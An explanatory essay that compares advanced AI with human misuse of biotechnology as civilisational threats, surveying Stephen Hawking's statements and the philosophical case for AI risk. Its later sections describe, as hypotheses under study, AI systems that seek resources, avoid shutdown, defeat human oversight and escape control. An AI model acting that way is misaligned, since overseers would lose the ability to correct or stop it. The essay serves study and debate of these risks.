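# Advanced AI or Human Misuse of Biotechnology: Which Is the Greater Threat to Civilisation, and How Public Figures Have Compared Them

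## The two dangers and what "greater threat" can mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology are among the technologies that researchers name most often when they ask what could end civilisation, or the human species, in the coming century. AI means computer systems that perform tasks at or near human level. Advanced AI matches or exceeds people at most such tasks and can act with little supervision. Biotechnology covers the techniques for altering or making living things, from vaccine production to the redesign of a virus. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned of both. Scientists, philosophers, company heads and forecasters disagree about which is worse. Some of this disagreement has little to do with evidence and arises because the two dangers overlap and "greater" has several meanings.

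### What people fear from each technology

Fears about AI differ in whether a person intends the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, separates "malicious use" from "malfunctions". In malicious use, or misuse, a user asks the system for something harmful, such as a cyberattack, a fraud or help with a weapon, and the system does it. Malfunctions range from everyday errors to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

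According to Bengio and colleagues, that would require three things. AI systems would need the ability to defeat human oversight and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they could do damage. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

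Humans could lose control of an AI system even if it does not hate them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system built to complete a task may take actions that gain it resources or keep it running because they make completion more likely, though not every capable system must behave this way. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of extinction risks, describes an extreme version in which a highly capable system bypasses human oversight and changes the earth's environment on a vast scale, and people die because its goals gave no weight to their survival.

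One fear about biotechnology is that a state, a group or an individual will deliberately release a pathogen. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits such weapons, but leading states ran large programmes in the past, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it conceivable that some do so now in secret. Few groups want mass death for its own sake, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its few thousand members. It tried to make a biological weapon and carried out nerve-agent attacks. As the science advances, such a group would need less money, skill and equipment.

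The other fear is a laboratory accident, in which a pathogen escapes from research that nobody meant to be harmful. An accident is not strictly misuse, but comparisons with AI often count it among the biological dangers. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, groups natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together as "severe pandemics". A figure for "pandemic risk" may therefore include much that has nothing to do with misuse.

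Both technologies are *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can serve beneficial and harmful ends. ÓhÉigeartaigh, then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied the term to both fields in an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay. Advances in biotechnology will cure diseases, but they could also lead to an accidental release or a more powerful weapon. This makes policy hard, because a restriction broad enough to stop harmful work tends to stop medical work too. There are also few restrictions so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguards.

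ÓhÉigeartaigh likens AI to the steam engine, a general-purpose technology that has uses almost everywhere and speeds up work on other technologies. This also complicates the comparison between AI and biotechnology, because AI speeds up work on biotechnology.

### Four cases

Sorting the dangers by who acts, and with what, gives four cases.

| Case | What happens | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| People using biology | People release a pathogen, or a laboratory loses one by accident, and AI plays no essential part | Biotechnology |
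| People using AI | People turn AI systems on other people by non-biological means, such as cyberattacks or warfare | AI, or human misuse |
| People using AI to do biology | People cause an outbreak with a pathogen that AI helped them to design or produce | Either, or both |
| AI acting on its own | AI systems that nobody can stop or correct cause the harm, possibly by biological means | AI |

The question "AI or biotechnology?" clearly separates people misusing biology from AI acting on its own, but it doesn't clearly place people who use AI to attack others. Those attacks use AI, but their cause is a human decision, as in a biological attack. Anyone who thinks human malice is the root problem will want to group AI-assisted cyberattacks with bioterrorism and treat AI acting on its own as a separate danger.

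The use of AI to do biology is the hardest case to classify, and published classifications disagree on where it belongs. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, treats it as an extension of biological risk, which used to mean laboratory accidents and malicious misuse and which AI may now amplify by making expertise easier to get and design work faster. Bengio and colleagues instead list biological weapons among the malicious uses of AI. The AI developer NAVER's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), divides AI harm into loss of control and misuse, and places biochemical weapons under misuse. One study could therefore count an attack under biotechnology while another counted the same attack under AI, and a reader who combined their totals would count it twice. How much this matters depends on how much AI helps attackers,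 which is disputed.

Even an AI acting on its own can blur the line between the two dangers if it uses biological means. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of AI risk analysis, includes the autonomous design and possible release of new pathogens among its examples of catastrophic AI risk. This possibility may also have influenced some experts' forecasts. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity. The biological questions covered laboratory escapes and weapons use by states and by non-state actors. Experts gave higher overall estimates of deaths from pathogens than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers on each specific route. Williams suggests this may be because the experts had in mind a route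 that no question covered, such as release by an AI. In a comparison with *human misuse* of biotechnology, a release by an AI acting on its own counts as an AI danger because no human is misusing the technology.

### Levels of harm

People who call something a threat to civilisation may have any of four outcomes in mind.

A *catastrophe*, as the 2022 tournament defined it, is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the contest, finds it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5%. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might qualify. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that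 over two billion people could die if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests, although other modellers expect less soot and a milder outcome.

Other authors use a far lower threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, and Willis and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza killed far more than 10 million people. The same danger can look probable under the low threshold and remote under the high one, so two estimates of "catastrophic risk" are comparable only if they share a definition.

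*Civilisational collapse* is the lasting breakdown of states, trade and technology across most of the world, in which some people survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario from the biosecurity literature in which one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power and law enforcement until societies stop functioning. There is no agreed numerical threshold for collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki want analysts to specify which functions matter, measure their loss, and state what would count as recovery.

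*Extinction* is the death of all humans. An asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that hit the earth 66 million years ago, might cause it, though some scholars think pockets of people would survive. For practical purposes, the tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

*Existential catastrophe* is a broader term, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one way this could happen. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives others in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live badly. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for human extinction. This definition excludes more of what people fear from AI than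 of what they fear from a pathogen, because much of the fear about AI is that humans will survive but permanently lose their influence.

As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, global disruption need not lead to collapse, and collapse need not lead to extinction, because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and adapt. Someone who claims that a technology could kill everyone has to explain what would happen to the last survivors, not just show that it could kill a great many people.

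### Four meanings of "greater"

Even if people agree on a level of harm and on which cases to count, "greater" can mean more likely, nearer in time, deadlier if it happens, or more deserving of effort.

The difference between likelier and deadlier shows up in a simple piece of probability. Sienicki and Sienicki use it for AI, but it holds for any danger. Write *C* for a civilisation-scale catastrophe from a given source and *E* for an existential catastrophe from the same source. Then

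P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

P(*C*) is how likely the disaster is. P(*E* given *C*) is how likely the disaster is to become permanent once it has happened. One danger can be higher on the first figure and the other higher on the second. The final term covers existential outcomes that happen without a disaster first. For biotechnology it is probably close to zero, since a pathogen does its damage by making people ill on a large scale, but for AI it may not be. Comparing only sudden disasters will miss the gradual route that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back.

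How soon each danger could arrive is a separate question. States have already built biological weapons, and laboratories handle dangerous pathogens today. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, though they noted improvement in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Someone who accepts that judgement could consider biotechnology the greater threat over the next few years and AI the greater threat over the century.

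People who agree on every fact can still disagree about which threat is greater. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of killing a billion people this century, after which the survivors recover, and another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Multiplying chance by deaths gives an expected 100 million deaths for the first and 80 million for the second, so a person who counts only deaths among people now alive will rank the first higher. A person who also counts everyone who might have lived later will rank the second higher, probably by a wide margin, because extinction would prevent all of those lives.

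Greaves sets out the ethics behind this split. On a *totalist* view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so early extinction is an enormous loss. *Person-affecting* views tie value more closely to how outcomes affect particular people, and their implications for people who never come to exist are less clear. Views that put far more weight on preventing suffering than on adding happiness may not treat early extinction as bad at all. Research in virology or computer science cannot settle which of these views is right.

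Which danger is "more deserving of effort" depends on what the effort would achieve as well as on the size of the danger. Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from a severe pandemic, including faster development of medical countermeasures. For AI, they write that response and recovery are "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. After reading that, an official who believes AI is the larger danger could still spend the next million dollars on vaccines. Another might fund AI research instead, because so little of it exists to guide a plan.

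The practical reason to rank the dangers is to guide choices like these. Money, trained researchers and the attention of governments are limited, and what goes to one danger is usually unavailable for the other. The definition of a catastrophe can by itself affect where they go. Willis and colleagues observe that global catastrophes are usually understood as new and sudden, which excludes cancer, with about 10 million deaths a year, and cardiovascular disease, with more than 20 million. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites object that a focus on human extinction can draw attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples already suffer. Some measures, however, reduce risk from both AI and biotechnology. Bengio and colleagues describe screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving disease surveillance, which would help against a dangerous pathogen whether or not AI was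 used to make it.

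## What Stephen Hawking said about AI, biology and human aggression

Hawking, a Cambridge cosmologist and the author of *A Brief History of Time*, talked for more than twenty years about how humanity might end. He was warning about engineered viruses well before his AI warnings made headlines, and he sometimes raised both dangers on the same day. He did not rank one above the other in any of his best-known statements, so they don't support the common story that he was the voice of the AI side, opposed by critics who feared biotechnology more. Many of those statements were answers to a question, and the question often determined which danger he named.

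### The statements of 1996 and 2001

Much of what Hawking said later was already in his 1990s lecture *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996). He argued that people still have the aggressive impulses of cave dwellers, which once helped them survive but could now wipe them out. He called nuclear war "the most immediate danger" and also warned of the release of a genetically engineered virus and a runaway greenhouse effect.

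In the same lecture he presented genetic engineering as a remedy. He estimated that evolution changes the useful information in human DNA by only about one bit a year, which is far too slow to make people gentler in time. He predicted that people would therefore rewrite their own genes, first to cure disease and later to alter intelligence and aggression. He expected governments to ban this and some people to do it anyway, after which "unimproved" humans would probably die out or cease to matter. Near the end he said that machines would be better suited than human bodies to travel between the stars. He thought they might eventually replace DNA-based life, but he described this as a stage of evolution and did not list it among the dangers.

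In September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed mankind, intelligent robots or a genetically engineered "super race". His answer reached English readers in a distorted form. Paton Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001), in *The Observer*, reported that Hawking wanted people to modify their genes to keep ahead of computers, which were doubling their performance "every month". Associated Press' *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) reported the same advice but put the doubling time at 18 months.

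KurzweilAI then asked Hawking for his original English words and published them in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). He had said that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but only slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change. Computers, by contrast, doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, they would improve about 4,000-fold before the effect of one genetic change could be seen. He saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He urgently recommended connecting brains directly to computers so that the machines would add to human intelligence. Altering human DNA to stay ahead, the advice reported in the headlines, was at most a long-term supplement to this.

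A month later, on 16 October, the *Daily Telegraph* published the statement by Hawking that best fits the biotechnology side, in Highfield's (2001) *Colonies in space may be only hope, says Hawking*. The attacks of 11 September were five weeks old, and letters containing anthrax were arriving in American cities. According to a Reuters report that Molloy (2001) reposted to a mailing list, Hawking said, "In the long term, I am more worried about biology." He explained that nuclear weapons need large plants, but genetic engineering can be done in a small laboratory, and nobody can regulate every laboratory in the world. *HUMANS ARE DONE FOR, SAYS HAWKING* (2001), in the Mail & Guardian, adds his argument that people might, by accident or design, create a virus "that destroys us".

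Hawking was more worried about biology than about nuclear weapons. Just before saying so, he had said that 11 September was horrible but did not threaten the survival of the species as nuclear weapons do. He did not include AI in the comparison, but he did discuss it in the longer interview that the *Telegraph* ran the next day, *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (2001). He repeated his *Focus* answer almost word for word, including the danger that computers would take over.

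### The statements of 2014 to 2018

Hawking began discussing AI regularly in 2014. That spring he used the new film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, as the starting point for an article in *The Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A University of Cambridge notice (2014) described the article as a call for more research on AI's risks. In the near term, the four writers worried about weapons that choose their own targets, in the medium term about economic upheaval, and further ahead about machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They warned about both human misuse and loss of control, writing that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

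Hawking's most quoted sentence came on 2 December 2014. The BBC's interviewer explained in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that the question about AI arose from Hawking's new speech system, built by Intel and the British company SwiftKey, which learned which words he was likely to want next. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking answers that the simple forms of AI built so far had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Others in the field disputed this at once.

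The Financial Times article *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* quotes him at the same launch listing nuclear war, catastrophic global warming and genetically engineered viruses as threats to human survival. He also gave the newspaper a slightly updated version of his 2001 argument about 18 years and 18 months.

In February 2015, Hawking was showing the winner of a tourism competition around London's Science Museum when the winner asked which human shortcoming he would alter. He chose aggression, according to VisitBritain's *The human failing I would most like to correct is aggression*, and said that a major nuclear war would end civilisation and perhaps the human race. His answer was not about AI or biotechnology.

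Hawking gave his most careful account of AI in written answers to questions that Reddit users submitted in July 2015. He chose which questions to answer and replied in October (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023, *Science AMA Series*). *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchanges on AI. A teacher asked whether it was naive to dismiss the "evil AI" of the *Terminator* films. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent such warnings and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He said a very capable system with goals unlike ours might harm people in the way a dam builder floods an anthill without hating ants. He credited the researcher Steve Omohundro with the point that such a system would probably seek survival and resources as a means to almost any goal. Asked about automation, he said the outcome would depend on whether the owners of the machines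 shared the wealth.

Hawking did not mention AI when an audience member at his BBC Reith Lectures in January 2016 asked whether the world would end naturally or "will man destroy it first". Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats* reports that he repeated the 2014 list of nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. He said a disaster might be unlikely in any one year but becomes "a near certainty" over the next thousand or ten thousand years. The lectures were about black holes, and the text of the first, Hawking (2016), *BBC Reith Lecture*, contains nothing about threats to humanity.

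This claim is about how small chances add up. If the chance of disaster is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If "near certainty" means 95%, reaching it in a thousand years requires a yearly chance of about 0.3%, or 26% over a century. Reaching it in ten thousand years requires about 0.03% a year, or 3% over a century. His phrasing fits both, so we can infer little from it about the danger to people now alive, and he didn't divide the total among the three threats. He expected some people to survive because humans should have spread into space by then. BBC's *Hawking: Humans at risk of lethal 'own goal'* reports that he also thought people could recognise the dangers and control them.

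That October, Hawking spoke about AI again at the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he predicted that powerful AI would be one or the other, adding, "We do not yet know which." He mentioned autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption, and the possibility that AI would develop a will in conflict with ours.

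In March 2017, Hawking returned to the subject of aggression in an interview with *The Times*, just after receiving the Honorary Freedom of the City of London (Centre for Theoretical Cosmology, *Stephen Hawking receives Honorary Freedom of the City of London*). He said that evolution had made aggression useful but that, with modern technology, it "may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war" (Sulleyman, 2017, *Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*). He suggested that some form of world government might help contain global threats, though it could become a tyranny.

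In November Hawking spoke by video to a technology conference in Lisbon, at the invitation of an AI company that specialises in fraud prevention. He said that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of our civilisation, and called himself an optimist. The National's headline from the speech, *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'*, included only the second possibility. Hawking also said that nobody could know whether AI would help people infinitely, sideline them or destroy them, which closely follows what Rollo Carpenter, a chatbot designer, had told the BBC in 2014 in reply to Hawking.

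*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* appeared in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. De Haldevang writes in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* that the book names an asteroid collision as the number one threat and climate change as a more immediate one. The book is weak evidence of what Hawking believed at the end of his life, because some of its most quoted passages are much older. The paragraph on AI and the anthill comes from the Reddit answers, and the prediction about "unimproved humans" comes from the 1996 lecture.

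### Conflict, change or different questions

Genetic engineering is a dual-use technology, so Hawking could consistently welcome changes to human genes and fear the creation of a virus. But he never explained how people could spread the skills for changing human genes without also spreading those for creating a virus. Some contemporaries thought he was contradicting himself. In October 2001 The Register's *Stephen Hawking predicts bio-engineering catastrophe* mocked him for promoting genetic engineering one month and predicting doom from it the next.

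There is a more serious tension in what Hawking thought people could do about these dangers. In 2001 he argued that regulators could not reach every laboratory, and he looked to space colonies for safety. In 2016 he said that people could recognise and control the dangers, although he put self-sustaining colonies at least a hundred years away. If regulators cannot reach every laboratory, there is little reason to be confident that people can control the dangers from biology.

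Hawking also listed different threats on different occasions. When he received the Royal Society's Copley medal, he named an asteroid collision or nuclear war, according to Mongabay's *To avoid extinction humans must colonize space says Hawking* (2006). On his seventieth birthday he named nuclear war or global warming, according to UPI's *Hawking: Mankind must colonize space* (2012). In June 2016 he told the interviewer Larry King that pollution and overcrowding had got worse and that governments were in an AI arms race. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking says pollution and 'stupidity' still biggest threats to mankind* presented this as a ranking, though none of its quotations contains one. The table leaves out occasions devoted to AI alone.

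| Occasion | AI | Engineered virus or biological war | Nuclear war | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, lecture on life in the universe | No | Yes | Yes | Runaway greenhouse effect |
| October 2001, *Telegraph* interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| November 2006, Copley medal | No | No | Yes | Asteroid |
| January 2012, seventieth birthday | No | No | Yes | Global warming |
| December 2014, speech system launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Global warming |
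| February 2015, question on human failings | No | No | Yes | None |
| January 2016, question on how the world will end | No | Yes | Yes | Global warming |
| June 2016, Larry King interview | Yes | No | No | Pollution, overcrowding |
| March 2017, *Times* interview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Global warming, loss of species |

Hawking mentioned nuclear war more often than either AI or biology. When he left a threat out, that is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about it. He omitted engineered viruses in 2006 but mentioned them again in 2014, and he omitted AI in January 2016, between two of his best-known statements about it.

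Over time, Hawking said more about AI and changed his account of how it could become a threat. In 2001, and still in December 2014, he described fast-improving machines overtaking slowly evolving humans. By October 2015 he was describing a mismatch between machine and human goals, an idea he took from people who worked on the subject. He did not develop his account of biology in the same way. After 2001 he usually mentioned engineered viruses only briefly in a list, without further argument.

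Hawking also traced the two dangers to different causes. Biological war comes from human aggression, and an escaped virus from a mistake. The AI danger in his Reddit answers requires only a capable system with the wrong goals, without any aggressor. This explains why AI fits badly into his remarks on aggression and why he could hold both views without choosing between them. It also means that a calmer, kinder humanity would face less danger from weapons of every kind, including autonomous ones, but could still build a machine it could not control. In a much-quoted answer, cited in a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2010), he hoped that genetic engineering might make people "wise and less aggressive".

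### What the press remembered

Journalists mostly remembered Hawking's warnings about AI. In 2015, Lewis's *Stephen Hawking: Human Aggression Could 'Destroy Us All'* covered his Science Museum remark and listed his earlier warnings, which included AI and hostile aliens but not viruses. Eleven months later, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's birthday* described his "most terrifying quotes" as being about human barbarity, AI and aliens. By March 2016, his name could stand for a position on AI. In *Bill Gates on Reddit*, Hutt (2016) used the headline "I agree with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about artificial intelligence". Sciencing's *The One Thing Humans Must Do To Avoid Extinction* presents even his 2001 interview about a doomsday virus mainly as a call to colonise space.

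The quotation that most outlets carried from Hawking's 2017 interview with *The Times* was about aggression and named nuclear and biological war. Yet The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop a robot uprising* made AI the subject, and RT's *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop robot apocalypse* went further. The interview did mention AI. The Express Tribune's *Technological advancements may destroy human race, warns Stephen Hawking* reports that *The Times* listed "uncontrollable artificial intelligence" as one of his three concerns, between species extinction and global warming. The headline of Abramson (2017), *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’*, was closer to what he had said.

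Critics who feared biotechnology more, the other half of the common story, are even harder to find in the coverage. Sue Mayer of the policy group Genewatch, whom Paton Walsh quoted in 2001, called it naive to think that genetic engineering would keep people ahead of computers. She was criticising Hawking's remedy and did not claim that biology was the larger threat. Benny Peiser, who studied apocalyptic movements at Liverpool John Moores University, thought Hawking had exaggerated the *biological* danger. Hawking's Cambridge colleague Martin Rees became well known for warning about biotechnology, but Hawking had issued a similar warning himself, so this does not make them opponents.

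### A physicist's authority

Peiser also questioned whether anyone should take the predictions seriously. In a Space.com report that Molloy (2001) reposted, he called the virus warning "regrettable hype" and noted that a year earlier Hawking had expected global warming to make the earth as deadly as Venus. He found the choice of scenarios arbitrary and objected that such prophecies overlook people's growing ability to find remedies. The table supports his view that the choice was arbitrary, since Hawking offered no estimates that would let anyone compare the scenarios.

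Others gave his name great weight. Techsauce's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) quotes the chief executive of the Lisbon conference as saying that "when he speaks we all should listen". An academic writing for The Conversation in 2014 was glad that someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised the issue. That is reasonable, because fame can draw attention to an argument, though it doesn't make the argument any stronger.

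How much Hawking's expertise counts depends on the claim. Three of the 2014 article's four authors were physicists, and its claim that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain was within their field. But that claim establishes only that such machines are possible. Whether they would improve themselves rapidly is a question for computer science, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, told *The Christian Science Monitor* that he saw no sound basis in that field for expecting a sudden acceleration. Not all specialists agreed with him. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that people cannot fully specify the objectives they give to machines, or foresee the harm a highly capable machine would do in pursuing a wrong one. Hawking told Reddit users that AI researchers had no consensus on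 when such machines would be built, and that users should distrust anyone who claimed to know.

Hawking had access to specialists through his seats on the advisory boards of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. His later statements on AI draw on that circle's ideas. This made him better informed, but it also means his warnings were not independent confirmation of what those groups already believed.

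Hawking had no comparable expertise in biology or human nature. His point that a laboratory is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons plant is sensible as a comment on regulation, but it leaves open how hard it would be to make a virus that could kill everyone, which is a question for virologists and epidemiologists. *Stephen Hawking: No Anthropologist*, an article by a political group called the World Socialist Movement, objects to his claim that evolution "hard-wired" aggression into human genes and cites critics of the idea that humans have an instinct to fight. The group has its own reasons to want human nature to be changeable, but it is right that work on black holes gave Hawking no special knowledge of the matter. His warning about nuclear and biological war does not depend on the claim about genes, because it requires only that people be willing to use such weapons, whether they inherit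 that willingness or learn it.

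## The case that advanced AI is the greater danger

In 2015 the technology investor Sam Altman, who helped found the AI company OpenAI later that year, compared the two threats directly, which Hawking never did. His blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were "more certain to happen" but unlikely to kill every human being, whereas a superhuman machine could.

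On this view, a biological catastrophe is more likely than an AI catastrophe but would be less deadly. If it is ten times as likely, AI poses the greater risk of extinction only if an AI catastrophe is more than ten times as likely to kill everyone. Altman gave no figures for how likely or how deadly either catastrophe would be.

Like Hawking in his anthill example, Altman thought a machine might kill people without malice while pursuing some other goal. He didn't explain why a virus would leave survivors or how a machine would kill everyone. In the second part of the post, he predicted that the first serious dangers from AI would involve people and machines working together.

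Others have argued the case more fully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the theory. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, used it in *The Precipice* (2020) to rank AI above engineered pandemics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gave it its bleakest form in a 2025 book. The argument has four steps:

1. People build AI systems more capable than themselves.
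2. The goals of those systems differ from human goals.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People cannot correct the result.

In MIRI's *The Problem*, a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, even if it has no feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish, for example, finds another way to win when an opponent blocks one plan.

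Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objects in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* that all such scenarios depend on a long chain of "ifs" and fail if any one of them is false. He is partly right. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of being true. At 50% each, it has about a 6% chance. Moderate doubt about every step therefore makes the danger much less likely, but a 6% chance of losing control of the future would still be a very large risk.

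### Building systems more capable than people

MIRI gives several reasons to expect AI to overtake people at science, strategy and persuasion. The leading companies are trying to build such systems, and nothing suggests that human ability is a natural limit. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. AI systems could also speed up the research used to build better ones.

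The argument is weakest where it generalises from games to the real world. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Scientific and military work offers no such practice, and experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI accepts that testing would slow down a fast-thinking system, but expects the system to find ways to manage with fewer tests.

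A more common objection is that no such system exists. Shermer quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. Shermer added that AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had already answered the first point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, but he wanted safety work to start because he thought that work would take several decades.

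The objection is still true in late 2026, since no publicly known system outperforms people at nearly everything, but it is much less reassuring than it was when Shermer wrote in 2017. AI systems now finish long pieces of software work with little supervision and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They still fail at some things that people find easy, but progress has been too fast for anyone to rely on the slow development that Shermer described. This pace also undermines Muehlhauser's plan, which assumed that researchers would have decades to work.

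### Goals that differ from ours

Bostrom's contribution to the second step is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent system could in principle care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be very good at these without having any benevolence, which people associate with wisdom.

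The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not show how easily designers could give a system any particular goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary on his later book, also points out how much depends on what designers "could" build. Developers try to make systems that people will find useful, so the argument needs a reason to think they will fail.

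Ord argues in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book published in Nautilus, that it would be hard to align AI systems with human values. Many AI systems learn by receiving rewards for some actions and not others. Human values are too complex for designers to write into the rewards by hand, and researchers cannot yet infer them reliably from what people do. People also disagree with one another and change their minds. Any attempt to copy human values would therefore be flawed, and flaws that are harmless in a weak system could matter enormously in a powerful one. Ord adds that some developers will care more about profit or winning wars than about human values in general.

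MIRI thinks the problem is more fundamental, because training shapes what a system does without giving developers direct control over the goals the system develops. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that once led them to good food and now leads them to junk food.

The analogy is suggestive but limited, because no one directed evolution or inspected its results, whereas developers can test a system and train it again. MIRI itself says that modern training is much less random than natural selection. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, including how difficult *alignment* is, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

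In a longer extract reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord responds to sceptics who sometimes joke that the argument needs a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted this. He says that the machine would see it, but that researchers do not know how to make a system respond by changing its goals to match ours.

### Why most goals favour resources and survival

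Hawking took from Omohundro the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*, and his list of such aims also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better and improving technology.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Shermer quotes, thinks such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. An intelligent system might solve problems well without wanting to dominate anyone. Bostrom can agree with much of this, since his orthogonality thesis also denies that intelligence brings any particular motive. But his argument doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. He points out that few people feel an urge to fill in a tax return, yet many do it because failing to would interfere with other things they want. A system could likewise seek power because lacking it would interfere with its other goals.

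Shermer also cites the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that an AI that wants things can be punished for behaving badly. Punishment works only while people can carry it out. Bostrom warns that a system might cooperate because cooperation serves its goal, and stop as soon as its situation changes.

The third step is weakest where it moves from "useful" to "catastrophic". A student who wants good marks has some use for money and influence but no reason to conquer a continent. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the argument, concedes that convergence alone is not enough, and that a wide variety of goals would have to favour strategies that kill everyone, given the opportunity.

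MIRI gives three reasons why advanced AI systems might wipe out humanity. A system could have other uses for the matter and energy people depend on, it could want to prevent people from building a rival, and its industrial construction could be vast enough to make the earth uninhabitable as a side effect. These reasons apply best to a system with open-ended goals and overwhelming power. Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition of resources is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. He allows that systems without the technology to do so, or in competition with equals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

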